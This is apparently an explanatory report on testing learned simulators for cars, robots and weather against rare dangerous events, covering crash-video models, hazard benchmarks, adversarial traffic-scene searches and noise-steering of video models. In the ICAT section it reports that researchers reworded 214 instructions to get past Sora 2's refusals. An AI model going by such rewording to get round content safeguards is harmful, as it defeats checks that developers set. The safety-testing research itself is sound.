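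### What the retraining changed

The neutral model began as Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that turns an image into a video. The researchers first tuned its main network on 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, 6,194 of which showed crashes. They repeated clips with turns five times because straight driving dominated the data.

They then froze this network and trained an added branch that takes in the planned path and, where available, boxes marking other road users. They applied the extra weighting for other road users only in this stage. They also hid the boxes for part of many clips, so that the model learned to predict how other road users would move without the boxes. The two stages together took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so adding crashes to an existing video model does not take much compute if a few thousand accident clips are available.

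The neutral model had an advantage in the comparison, partly because it was trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. It had therefore learned from the same kind of footage it was tested on, with paths estimated by the same software. Vista and GEM ran as their developers had released them.

The other concerns the path, which the models received as four points, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start. In the half-second test, all four points therefore describe where the car went after the impact. If the crash stopped the car, its path would look much like hard braking, and a model trained on careful drivers could reasonably show the car braking. The neutral model had trained on thousands of crash clips with paths like this and may have learned to associate them with collisions. A planner would supply the path it intended the car to take, which would not reflect an impact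 that had not happened yet.

The size of this effect is unknown. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because Vista and GEM also had low recall from the earlier starts, which include one or two points from before the impact. Even so, the effect means neither the 9 per cent nor the 86 per cent is a reliable estimate of how the models would perform with a planner's intended paths.

### Choosing between two actions

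The Wisconsin researchers also tested whether better rollouts lead to better decisions. For each candidate path, the model generates one video. Software detects the other road users in it, estimates how close they come to the car, and calculates

score = S · (5 · TTC + 5 · P + 2 · C) / 12.

Here TTC measures how long the car keeps a clearance of more than one metre, P measures appropriate progress and C measures comfort, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre. Otherwise it is at most 0.5, and it is lower when the close approach happens earlier. The planner picks the path with the higher score, so a rollout that leaves out a collision can give a dangerous path too high a score.

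The first test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving plans against recorded traffic. Two existing driving systems each proposed a path, and the researchers chose scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would give an average score of 0.959. Choosing with Vista's rollouts gave 0.637, and choosing with the neutral model's gave 0.783. These averages correspond to roughly 60 to 65 per cent correct choices for Vista and about 80 per cent for the neutral model, compared with 50 per cent for random choice.

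In the second test, the researchers drove a van at low speed towards a pedestrian dummy that they pulled across its path on a cart. They made six runs and took ten camera images from each, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the safety driver was responding to it. The software had to choose between driving on and braking, and the safety driver's action counted as correct.

Vista's rollouts led to the right choice every time before the crossing, but in only 30 per cent of cases during it. The neutral model's rollouts led to the right choice in 90 per cent of cases before the crossing and every time during it. Its three errors all involved braking slightly early. In one image from the crossing, the neutral model scored braking at 0.98 and continuing to drive at 0.06, while Vista scored them at 0.59 and 0.75.

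The van test is useful because neither model had trained on anything recorded there, and because the planned paths could not reveal a crash. It is also very small. Ten images from one run are far from independent, so the evidence amounts to six encounters with a dummy at walking or jogging pace. In both tests, the researchers who built the neutral model also designed the score and selected the scenes, although they fixed the scoring parameters beforehand and used the same ones for Vista. A replication by another group, with near misses and several rollouts per scene, would be more informative than another test of the same design. Slow generation is a separate obstacle, since one 25-frame video took 23 seconds.

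### Unsafe actions in a model of safe driving

The dashcam scenes test whether a model shows the consequences of a collision course. A related problem arises when the ego vehicle does something no careful driver would do. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReSim* that models trained only on expert driving simulate such actions poorly. When given a command to steer off the road, Vista kept the vehicle on it. Another model, trained on real driving without simulated data, could follow an unsafe path only by distorting the scene.

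To fix this, Yang and colleagues created the missing behaviour in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator. A competent driving program controlled the car for one second, then a deliberately bad one took over for four. The bad program turned at random, forced its way into another lane or, to cause a rear-end collision, disabled the brakes and applied full throttle. The team collected 88,000 CARLA clips, about half of them hazardous. They added these to 85,000 clips of expert driving from NAVSIM, which included recorded paths, and 4 million clips of online driving video, which did not. The real footage was meant to teach the model what roads look like, and the CARLA clips were meant to teach it what happens when someone drives badly.

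Yang and colleagues also added more noise during training, drawing two-thirds of the noise levels, instead of half, from the noisier half of the range. They did this because, with little noise, a network can restore a frame by averaging its neighbours without learning how anything moves. Given the results of Dennehy and colleagues, the extra noise may also help the network learn how common each outcome is, but ReSim did not test that.

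Fifteen people compared videos of unsafe paths generated by Vista, ReSim and a version of ReSim trained without the simulated clips. They most often chose the full ReSim model, both for realism and for following the path. On ordinary paths from a dataset that none of the models had trained on, the average deviation from the prescribed path was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without simulated data and 0.86 for the full model. Most of the improvement over Vista on these ordinary paths therefore came from something other than the simulated clips. Even real videos had a measured deviation of 0.58, because the software that recovers a path from video makes errors.

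The same pattern appears in a selection test on 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two driving systems failed. Yang and colleagues trained a second network on CARLA clips to score a video for collisions, driving off the road and similar faults. Using its scores of ReSim's rollouts to choose between the two systems' paths raised the average benchmark score to 74.1, compared with about 47 for either system alone and 94.2 for perfect selection. Without the simulated clips in ReSim's training, the score was 69.7, equivalent to about 14 fewer correct choices out of 300. A selection rule based on Vista's uncertainty reached 59.2, worse than the 66.8 from averaging the two proposed paths.

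ReSim shows that a model can learn from examples in an artificial world to carry out unsafe actions in realistic scenes. It does not report collision recall, so we do not know how often an unsafe path that should end in a crash does so in the rollout. The hazards are also limited to ones that the ego vehicle causes and that its planned path largely reveals.

Yang and colleagues intended this dependence on the path. During training, they withheld the path in half of the NAVSIM clips but in none of the CARLA clips, partly to stop the bad driving from affecting how the model represents normal behaviour. Without a planned path, ReSim should therefore still produce mostly careful driving. One remaining failure shown in the paper is a car that passes through a parapet, which is another way a rollout can leave out a collision.

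### Hot oil and other household dangers

For robots, the hazards are more varied and accident footage is harder to find, so Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, built a test from written evidence. They collected 88 sources and extracted 350 descriptions of how a particular action leads to harm. Only 42 came from incident reports. A language model derived the other 308 from safety standards and guidance by inferring what would happen if someone broke the rule.

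The result is 909 cases set in homes, laboratories and factories. Each has an image of the starting situation, an instruction describing what the robot does, and a documented consequence that the video system does not receive. In one case, the robot puts frozen food into hot oil. The ice turns to steam, which throws burning oil out of the pan. A suitable rollout has to preserve the starting conditions, carry out the action and show the right kind of harm at about the right severity. Three trained people judged each video on all three points.

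Lai and colleagues tested six systems that generate video from an image and a text instruction. Each system produced eight videos per case, and the main results use the best one. Google's Veo 3.1 got the whole sequence right in 13.3 per cent of cases, OpenAI's Sora 2 in 7.4 per cent, and the other four systems in none.

Some of these failures are unrelated to hazards because the robot did not perform the action. The table therefore includes only cases in which the best video had the right scene and action. The last column comes from a separate test on 200 cases, in which the instruction also stated the harmful outcome.

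| System | Clip length | Cases with scene and action right | Documented harm also shown | Harm shown when the instruction states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 8 s | 515 | 121 (23.5%) | 94.5% |
| Sora 2 | 8 s | 387 | 67 (17.3%) | 93% |
| Wan2.5 | 5 s | 330 | 0 | 92% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 5 s | 283 | 0 | 84.5% |
| WoW-1 | 5 s | 242 | 0 | 84% |
| HunyuanVideo | 5 s | 229 | 0 | 86% |

The last column uses a looser criterion, since the harm only had to appear, but the contrast is still clear. All six systems can draw a fire or an explosion, yet when given only the scene and the action, four of them never produced the documented harm in their best videos. They seem to lack knowledge of the link between cause and effect. Lai and colleagues caution that the test cannot separate poor physical prediction from a tendency to avoid depicting harm, which developers may have trained into the systems.

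Veo 3.1's videos most often showed only part of the harm or got its severity wrong, which happened in 46 per cent of its 515 cases. In another 30 per cent, they showed no harm. Across all six systems, 1,385 videos had the right scene and action but scored zero for the outcome. Two people rewatched these and found some other plausible hazard in only 117. In the rest, events continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

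Whether Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 showed a serious hazard depended partly on whether its cause was present. Lai and colleagues wrote safe versions of 72 cases by changing a single condition, such as using thawed and dried food instead of frozen. In the 68 pairs where Veo 3.1 got both scenes and both actions right, it showed a serious hazard in 16 of the risky versions and 2 of the safe ones. In the 52 such pairs for Sora 2, a serious hazard appeared in 9 of the risky versions and 1 of the safe ones.

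The results for eight videos also suggest that generating a few more per case would add little. Of all Veo 3.1's videos with the right scene and action, 14.7 per cent showed the documented harm. If that chance were the same in every case, taking the best of several such videos should have raised the figure well above the observed 23.5 per cent. The small increase suggests that Veo 3.1 shows some hazards repeatedly and most of them hardly ever. This is only an indication, because the number of usable videos varied from case to case.

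The benchmark has no real-world rates to compare with these figures. Sodium always reacts when dropped into water, but frozen food does not always start a fire in hot oil, so a perfect simulator would score below 100 per cent on single videos. Veo 3.1's 14.7 per cent might be close to the real rate for some of the hazards. Low real rates are a weaker explanation for the zeros, because each case had eight attempts and the collection includes some near-certain outcomes.

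Clip length may be part of the explanation. The two systems that showed any documented harm were the only two that produced eight-second clips. According to the sources, the harm begins within three seconds of the action in 94 per cent of cases, but if a robot takes four seconds to reach the pan, a five-second clip leaves little time for a fire. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much time remained after the action.

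Company safeguards also complicate the comparison, because Sora 2 refused 42 per cent of requests and the researchers reworded the instructions for 214 cases to obtain videos. If its refusals on the original wording count as failures, its success rate among cases with the right scene and action falls from 17.3 to 16.0 per cent. Three safety experts checked 300 of the cases and approved only 84 per cent on every criterion, but removing the rejected cases hardly changed the results.

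### When robots learn from simulated failures

Robot training offers some indirect evidence that learned simulators can show things going wrong. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built Prophet, a world model that generates video of a robot from its commands. They trained it on large collections of robot recordings, then adapted it to each new setting with a few examples. They then trained a robot's control policy inside Prophet, using a separate vision-language model to score each rollout for success.

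The training method compares scores within a group of rollouts and favours actions that scored above the group's average. If every rollout in a group ended in success, the scores would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 24 to 30 per cent in success on real robots after this training. Such gains would be hard to explain if Prophet turned every clumsy movement into a successful one.

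But a dropped cup is much easier to learn than a kitchen fire. Robots often miss their grasp, and a dataset with many arms and objects is likely to contain many awkward movements and contacts. We also can't tell from the gains whether Prophet shows failures as often as they really occur, because a policy can improve as long as the better action usually gets the better score. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier models of this type were poor at producing realistic failures.

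They also compared the motion in Prophet's videos with that in real recordings of the same commands, measuring how far and in what direction each part of the image moved. This check would expose a simulated arm that departs from its commands, as the cars in Vista's rollouts did. It is less suited to small hazards. One of its measures averages the error over the whole image, so a missing splash of oil would barely change that average.

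### Storms withheld from training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of missing data. The neutral model differs from Vista in its training clips, objective and sampler, and the six video systems in *ICAT* differ from one another in almost everything. Weather researchers can run a cleaner experiment because they have decades of global records, can delete chosen events before training, and can check the forecasts against real storms.

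Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a learned simulator on rare storms in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain it. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 111 miles per hour). Others lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then used the models to forecast Category 5 storms (winds of at least 157 miles per hour) from 2018 to 2023.

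All versions forecast everyday global weather about equally well. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so training on weaker storms was not enough. The versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin still had some skill in that basin, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins. Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising, since the data implicitly identify the region.

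The network was the same each time and only the storms in its training data differed, so the missing examples caused the failure. This supports the explanation that the driving studies could only suggest. A good average score can hide such a failure, because a developer who looked only at global accuracy would have seen little difference between the versions.

A test of record-breaking weather gave a similar result without removing any data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) compared learned models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their temperature errors were larger when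 the old record was broken by a wider margin.

FourCastNet and the learned models in this comparison are deterministic, so each produces a single forecast. Training them to minimise average error pulls that forecast towards the average of the possible futures, which tends to weaken extremes. Probabilistic models can include an intense storm in some of their samples. An October 2026 evaluation of three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones found better results in several respects. This doesn't contradict the withholding experiment, because a model can do well on strong storms if its training data included similar ones.

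### From storms to traffic

The most useful lesson for driving is probably that examples of a rare event can come from another setting. Training on strong Pacific storms helped FourCastNet forecast strong Atlantic ones, much as bad driving simulated in CARLA helped ReSim and dashcam accidents helped the neutral model. A developer may not need recordings of crashes in every city if the training data contain the same kind of crash in some setting. But thousands of hours of gentle braking may help a model predict collisions as little as Category 2 storms helped FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms.

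The size of the effect does not transfer from cyclones to vehicle collisions. A cyclone becomes a Category 5 storm by strengthening along a continuous scale, under the same physical laws everywhere. A collision often depends on a small difference in timing and on what a person decides to do, and the motion changes abruptly on contact. This could make crashes harder to extrapolate to than storms. Some crashes could be easier, though, because a model that accurately continues two vehicles along their present paths will bring them together without having learned anything about crashes in general.

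A weather forecast does not depend on what the forecaster plans to do, so it can always be checked fairly against the weather that follows. A driving model is also harder to check because it has to predict the result of each action the car might take, and only one of those results can be observed. In the van test, the safety driver always braked for the dummy, so there was no real outcome to compare with the rollout in which the van drove on. A conventional simulator can supply such outcomes, but only according to its own rules for how vehicles and people behave.

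## How are dangerous situations created on purpose for cars and robots?

Recorded crashes make useful test scenes, but they are few and do not target a particular car's weaknesses. Engineers can instead make an ordinary scene more dangerous by changing the weather, putting an obstacle in the lane or having another driver cut in. They then run the software under test in the altered scene. Steering, by contrast, keeps the scene and the action fixed and changes only the outcome.

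*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) divides methods for creating dangerous traffic scenes into three groups. The first extracts or generates risky scenes from driving data, but is limited by the shortage of crashes in that data. The second builds scenes from traffic rules, accident statistics and expert knowledge. The third, which is the dominant group, is adversarial, meaning an algorithm controls the surroundings to make the tested car fail.

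### A search with two goals

An adversarial search can be written as an optimisation. Let x stand for the movements of the other road users. The search looks for the x that minimises

(distance from a collision) + λ · (implausibility of x),

where the planner under test reacts to x, and the weight λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is tiny, the search soon finds a crash, perhaps by making a parked van leap sideways. If λ is very large, the search returns ordinary traffic. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this as a recurring tension in the field. The difficult part is measuring implausibility.

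### STRIVE

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned model of traffic to measure how probable a vehicle's movement is. Its system, STRIVE, summarises each vehicle's next six seconds of motion as a short list of numbers called a latent vector, z. One network assigns a probability to each z, given the map and the last two seconds of motion. Another, the decoder, turns z into accelerations. A simple model of steering converts these into a path, so even an improbable z produces a movement that a vehicle could physically make.

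The search works as follows:

1. STRIVE takes an eight-second recorded scene and finds the latent vectors that reproduce it. The first two seconds stay fixed.
2. The decoder turns the vectors into paths for the other vehicles, and the planner under test drives among them.
3. STRIVE adjusts a latent vector for the ego vehicle until the traffic model imitates what the planner just did. This imitation lets STRIVE compute gradients without access to the planner's code.
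4. A gradient step changes the other vehicles' vectors so as to bring one of them closer to the ego vehicle.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll. The first term measures the distance from a collision:

L_adv = Σ δ_it · ‖y_it − ŷ_t‖²,

where y_it is the position of vehicle i at time t and ŷ_t is the imitated position of the ego vehicle. The weights δ_it add up to 1 and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to contact. The search can therefore settle on an attacker as it goes along. The last two terms penalise departures from the recorded scene and collisions among the other vehicles or with the edge of the road.

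The realism penalty for N other vehicles is

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γ_i · log p(z_i), with γ_i = 1 − Σ_t δ_it.

For the likely attacker, γ_i is close to zero, so the penalty hardly applies. Rempe and colleagues did this because the traffic model had learned from data without collisions, another case of survivorship bias, and a strong penalty made it difficult for any vehicle to hit the planner. STRIVE compensates for this bias by relaxing the penalty, which leaves it weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash.

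A collision may also be unavoidable, for example if several cars box in the ego vehicle. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation that holds the other vehicles to their paths and searches for a plausible ego path that avoids them. If it finds none, it discards the scene.

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded sequences and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to yield a useful collision. A rule-based planner crashed in 1.2 per cent of these scenes as recorded and in 27.4 per cent after the search. STRIVE found a way to avoid the collision in 86.8 per cent of the crashes, so about 24 per cent of the scenes produced a crash that was known to be avoidable. The crashes also showed that the planner could not change lanes to avoid a vehicle coming from ahead or behind.

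The learned traffic model seems to have helped. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as those from a method that controlled a single attacker without the model. STRIVE also found a way to avoid 83.5 per cent of its crashes, compared with 73.4 per cent for the other method.

### Stress testing along likely paths

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that testers can almost always find a way to make a system fail. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment. They therefore searched for the most likely failure. They applied this approach to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then under development.

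In adaptive stress testing, a search agent chooses the disturbances x_t at each time step, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor. A separate model gives the probability of each disturbance in the current state s_t. The agent tries to maximise

∏ p(x_t | s_t), subject to the path ending in a failure.

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, needs this goal expressed as a series of rewards. The agent receives log p(x_t | s_t) at every step. At the end, it receives a bonus if a failure occurred, and otherwise a penalty equal to its distance from failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then to find a more likely one. Before the bonus, a path with three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores 3 · ln 0.1,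 or −6.9. This is higher than the −9.2 for a path with one disturbance of probability 1 in 10,000, so the agent learns to favor the first path.

The agent needs to control only the simulator's random numbers. This mattered for ACAS X because Lee and colleagues received it as a compiled program and could not see its internal state.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures than the tree search used earlier. "The most likely failure" is therefore only the most likely one found so far. It may also be unrepresentative, like the run of one hundred heads, because thousands of slightly less likely paths to a crash can together be far more probable than the single most likely path.

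### Guided diffusion for traffic

A diffusion model can generate vehicle paths in much the same way as it generates video. To obtain dangerous paths, an engineer writes a cost J(x) that is low when vehicles come close to each other, and aims to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) · e^(−J(x)). The score of this distribution is

∇ log [p(x) · e^(−J(x))] = ∇ log p(x) − ∇J(x).

At each denoising step, the sampler follows the learned score and also moves slightly in the direction that lowers the cost function. The model needs no retraining, and changing the cost function changes the kind of danger generated. As with classifier-free guidance, applying the formula to noisy intermediate paths only approximates the intended distribution.

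Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, argue that the errors from this repeated guidance can accumulate, causing jerky movements and cars that leave the road. Their generator is a flow model that produces accelerations and turning rates in one step. It then adjusts the finished output 30 times to reduce

L_guide = 50 · L_adv + 1 · L_map,

where L_adv adds up the distances from the selected vehicles to their nearest targets and L_map penalises leaving the road.

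In a comparison on 100 nuScenes scenes with five controlled vehicles, RiskFlow had a realism score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. CTG++ and CCDiff, two guided diffusion methods, scored 0.62 and 0.54, and STRIVE scored 0.32. STRIVE caused the most collisions, with a collision score of 0.86, against 0.55 for RiskFlow. Both scores are relative to the other results in the paper, and half of the realism score depends on how closely vehicles follow their recorded paths. The recordings contain no crashes, so even a realistic crash would lower the realism score.

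The collision counts are harder to interpret. Collisions occurred in 46 per cent of RiskFlow's scenes, but in 49 per cent of scenes from the same generator without guidance. The full system also caused slightly fewer collisions than the unguided generator with other numbers of controlled vehicles. Because the count includes contact between any two vehicles, many of these collisions probably come from the traffic model's errors and reveal little about a planner. The learned simulator also produces far too many hazards here, since real traffic does not crash in half of all short scenes.

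In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025), the attacker hit the ego vehicle in 38.2 per cent of scenes and left the road in 11.5 per cent. The paper reports 22.7 and 18.9 per cent for STRIVE, so its own method produced more crashes with less off-road driving. *CCFM* (2026) enforces realism more strictly. It selects the most threatening type of collision that is physically possible, then forces the attacker's path to satisfy fixed constraints for that type, while the other vehicles react normally.

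*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the user specify where the vehicles touch. A vision-language model sets how the attacker turns and changes speed, and a diffusion model generates the path. This method produced the target collision in 50.3 per cent of scenes at the first attempt and 68.0 per cent within three. If every scene had the same chance at each attempt, the figure after three would have been 88 per cent. The collision is evidently harder to produce in some scenes, either because the tested vehicle handles them well or because the search is not good enough.

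### Cameras, lidar and the Waymo World Model

The searches above move boxes around a map. Testing a car's perception also requires the images and distance measurements its sensors would produce. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model that generates camera images and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind.

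Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. A text prompt changes the weather or the time of day, or creates a whole scene, such as a flooded cul-de-sac or a street with an elephant in it. A layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Driving actions control the simulated car, so engineers can replay a recorded encounter in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have kept going. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

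Waymo's announcement shows examples but gives no evaluation figures. The company argues that its model can show situations its cars never encountered because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The experiment with withheld storms makes this transfer plausible, but its extent needs measuring, especially for lidar, since the model presumably had to infer an elephant's lidar reflections from those of other objects.

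Putting a hazard into the scene also does not guarantee that the model will simulate the harm, as the vanishing van in Vista's rollout showed. A layout command can place a truck facing the wrong way, but only a test such as collision recall can show whether the model then simulates the car hitting it.

### Edited scenes for robots

A robot's surroundings can be altered in a photograph. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, asked an image editor to change the lighting or the table's colour and height, or to add a laptop or a person. A vision-language model chose the best of four versions or rejected them all. The method then compared each edited image with ordinary training images, using the internal representation of the robot's control policy. Images that lay too far from the ordinary ones counted as anomalies, and

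predicted success rate = 1 − share of anomalous images.

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the formula gave the right answer in ordinary conditions, where the robot succeeded in about 65 per cent of its grasps. They then checked the predictions for two policies and 12 altered conditions in more than 500 trials on a real robot. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, though with about 20 trials per condition, chance could account for much of that. One policy's success rate fell to about 10 per cent when the table height changed, but barely changed when a person stood nearby. The method ranked these two conditions correctly.

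The researchers also used the predictions to decide where to collect about three more hours of training data, one in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success there rose by a factor of two to seven. But the method does not simulate the future. It uses only the first image of each attempt, cannot detect an invisible change such as a heavier object, and predicts failed grasps, which are usually harmless.

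Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind added the missing rollout, a simulated run of the robot's policy, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it predicts four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. To prepare a scene, an image editor changes the overhead view and a second version of Veo fills in the other three. The policy then acts inside the generated video for eight seconds.

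More than 1,600 real trials tested the simulator's predictions of task success. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately. For one policy in edited scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. In both cases, however, the predicted success rates were too low. One cause may be errors in the simulator's video, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

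To test safety, the team generated scenes paired with instructions, then used a language model to screen the pairs. Each pair had to contain a hazard that could be recognised only from the image and the instruction together. The team excluded obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without a simulation.

In one rollout, a robot instructed to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with physical props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. This is stronger evidence than any realism score, because the robot did what the video predicted. But the team does not report how many scenes it tried or how many predicted failures did not recur, so readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate.

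### Impossible or unavoidable

The main objection to all these methods is that a search rewarded for causing failures may return scenes that could never happen, or that no driver could survive. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, and counted any very close approach as a failure. In all 25 failures that ordinary adaptive stress testing returned, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped.

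Rewarding the agent for finding failures unlike its earlier ones produced a more varied set. The pedestrian still caused fifteen of the failures, but in four the car braked too little, and in six the second car followed too closely. In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of fault in traffic. The car was blameless in most collisions before this change, but afterwards it had behaved improperly in all of them.

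The result depends on how the rules are set. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂,

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b₁ is the braking required of the rear car, and b₂ is the hardest braking the front car can manage. Corso and colleagues used a response time of zero, because their simulated car had no built-in delay. With their values, two cars at 20 metres per second could drive bumper to bumper without breaking the rule. A response time of one second would require 23 metres between them.

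Whether a car was at fault is also a poor measure of whether it could have avoided the crash. Good drivers avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, so a test that discards those crashes will not reveal a car that fails to avoid them. Corso and colleagues note that their rule detects improper behaviour only once a collision is imminent, so it misses careless driving that led to the emergency.

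STRIVE directly tests whether a collision was avoidable by searching for an escape path. The search uses the future movements of every other vehicle, which a driver would not know, so it can prove that a safe path existed but not that a driver could have chosen it in time. If the search finds nothing, a safe path may still exist.

A fairer test would put a competent reference driver who doesn't know the future into the same scene. Lee and colleagues developed a similar method, called differential stress testing, to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. The agent looks for likely disturbances under which the new system fails and the old one does not. They intended the method for finding relative weaknesses, but each case it finds also shows that a real system could have avoided the failure.

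A steering model can rule out physically impossible movements, such as a van leaping sideways. It is harder to judge whether a person would ever drive a certain way. A model fitted to safe driving is unreliable for judging dangerous driving, and STRIVE had to relax its model's standard for plausible driving to find any crashes. Comparing the attacking vehicles' movements with recordings of real crashes would be a more independent check.

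### What a found failure proves

A failure found in simulation shows that the system fails in at least one simulated situation. It is evidence of a real defect if the situation can occur in reality, a competent driver could have coped, and the simulator predicted the system's behaviour correctly. One well-checked example can then justify a repair, as with the planner that could not change lanes. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, such methods generally cannot show that failures are absent.

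The share of scenes in which a search succeeds depends on the starting scenes, the effort and the rule for counting, as the figures for traffic show:

| Test | What counts | Share of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues, selected scenes as recorded | Planner collides with a vehicle | 1.2% |
| Rempe and colleagues, after the search | Planner collides with a vehicle | 27.4% |
| Li and colleagues, five controlled vehicles | Any two vehicles touch | 46% |
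| *CrashDiffuser*, one attempt | Target collision | 50.3% |
| *CrashDiffuser*, up to three attempts | Target collision | 68.0% |

None of these figures estimates how often a car would crash. The last one rose by 18 percentage points with two more attempts, although the tested vehicle was no more dangerous. Even the 1.2 per cent comes from scenes the researchers chose for their potential to produce a collision.

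The real failure rate is the probability of each situation times the probability of failure in it, summed over all situations. A search looks for situations where failure is likely and may reveal nothing about how often those situations occur. Suppose a planner always fails when a truck reverses across a motorway at night, which happens on one trip in 10 billion, and fails once in 1,000 times when the car ahead brakes hard, which happens on one trip in ten. Hard braking then causes a million times as many crashes, but a search that ignores probability will find the truck more easily. Adaptive stress testing would favour more likely paths, but it too returns individual failures without adding up their probabilities. Estimating a rate from these failures requires weighting each one by how often it would really occur.

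Treating generated failures as common can also make a system worse in ordinary situations. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes, its collision rate in new dangerous scenes fell from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent, but its rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Adding a separate mode for dangerous situations brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6 per cent and kept most of the improvement in dangerous scenes.

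## Can a video model be steered to show the bad outcome of a given action?

When a robot lifts an open bag of coffee beans and lowers it into a container, the beans may spill or stay in the bag, even if the robot makes the same movements each time. To find out whether these movements can end in a spill, an engineer must keep the scene and the action fixed and search only the part of the prediction that depends on chance.

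In many video world models, that part is the starting noise. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the same camera images, actions and starting noise ε always give the same video:

video = f(ε, observations, actions).

Each choice of ε produces one possible future, so to find a spill we need an ε that leads to one. Vista's ε consists of 921,600 numbers, so trying every possible ε is infeasible.

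### How StressDream searches the noise

Image researchers already use this kind of search to get better pictures, as in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024). Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, adapted it to world models for driving and robotics. Their method starts from random noise and repeats four steps, 20 times for the driving model and ten times for the robot model:

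1. The world model generates a video from the current noise.
2. A vision-language model receives the video and a yes-or-no question, such as whether coffee beans have spilled. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no).
3. The program estimates which change in the noise would raise this score, and combines it with penalties that keep the noise looking random.
4. It moves the noise a short distance in the resulting direction.

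StressDream then returns the video with the highest score. Because the score uses probabilities instead of the bare answer, it can guide the search even while the answer is still "no". For example, if the probability of "yes" rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the score rises from −4.6 to −2.2.

The penalties are necessary because a diffusion model learns to work from random Gaussian noise and may produce nonsense from anything else. The most probable single noise vector consists entirely of zeros, but a random draw never looks like that in practice, just as the biased coin almost never gives one hundred heads. Random noise with D numbers has a length close to √D, which is 960 for Vista, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. StressDream penalises three departures from typical noise:

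- The length is wrong. The penalty is (‖ε‖ − √D)².
- The numbers are correlated. The program shuffles them, cuts them into blocks of k numbers and computes the blocks' second-moment matrix Σ̂. For random noise this is close to the identity matrix I, so the penalty is ‖Σ̂ − I‖² / k.
- The noise contains smooth blotches or fine ripples. The penalty is the variance of its power across bands of spatial frequency.

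If the length still drifts more than 3 away from √D, the program rescales the noise.

Working out exactly how the noise affects the score would mean tracing the calculation back through all 50 denoising steps, which takes too much memory for Vista. Seo and colleagues use a shortcut:

∇_ε score ≈ β · ∇_video score,

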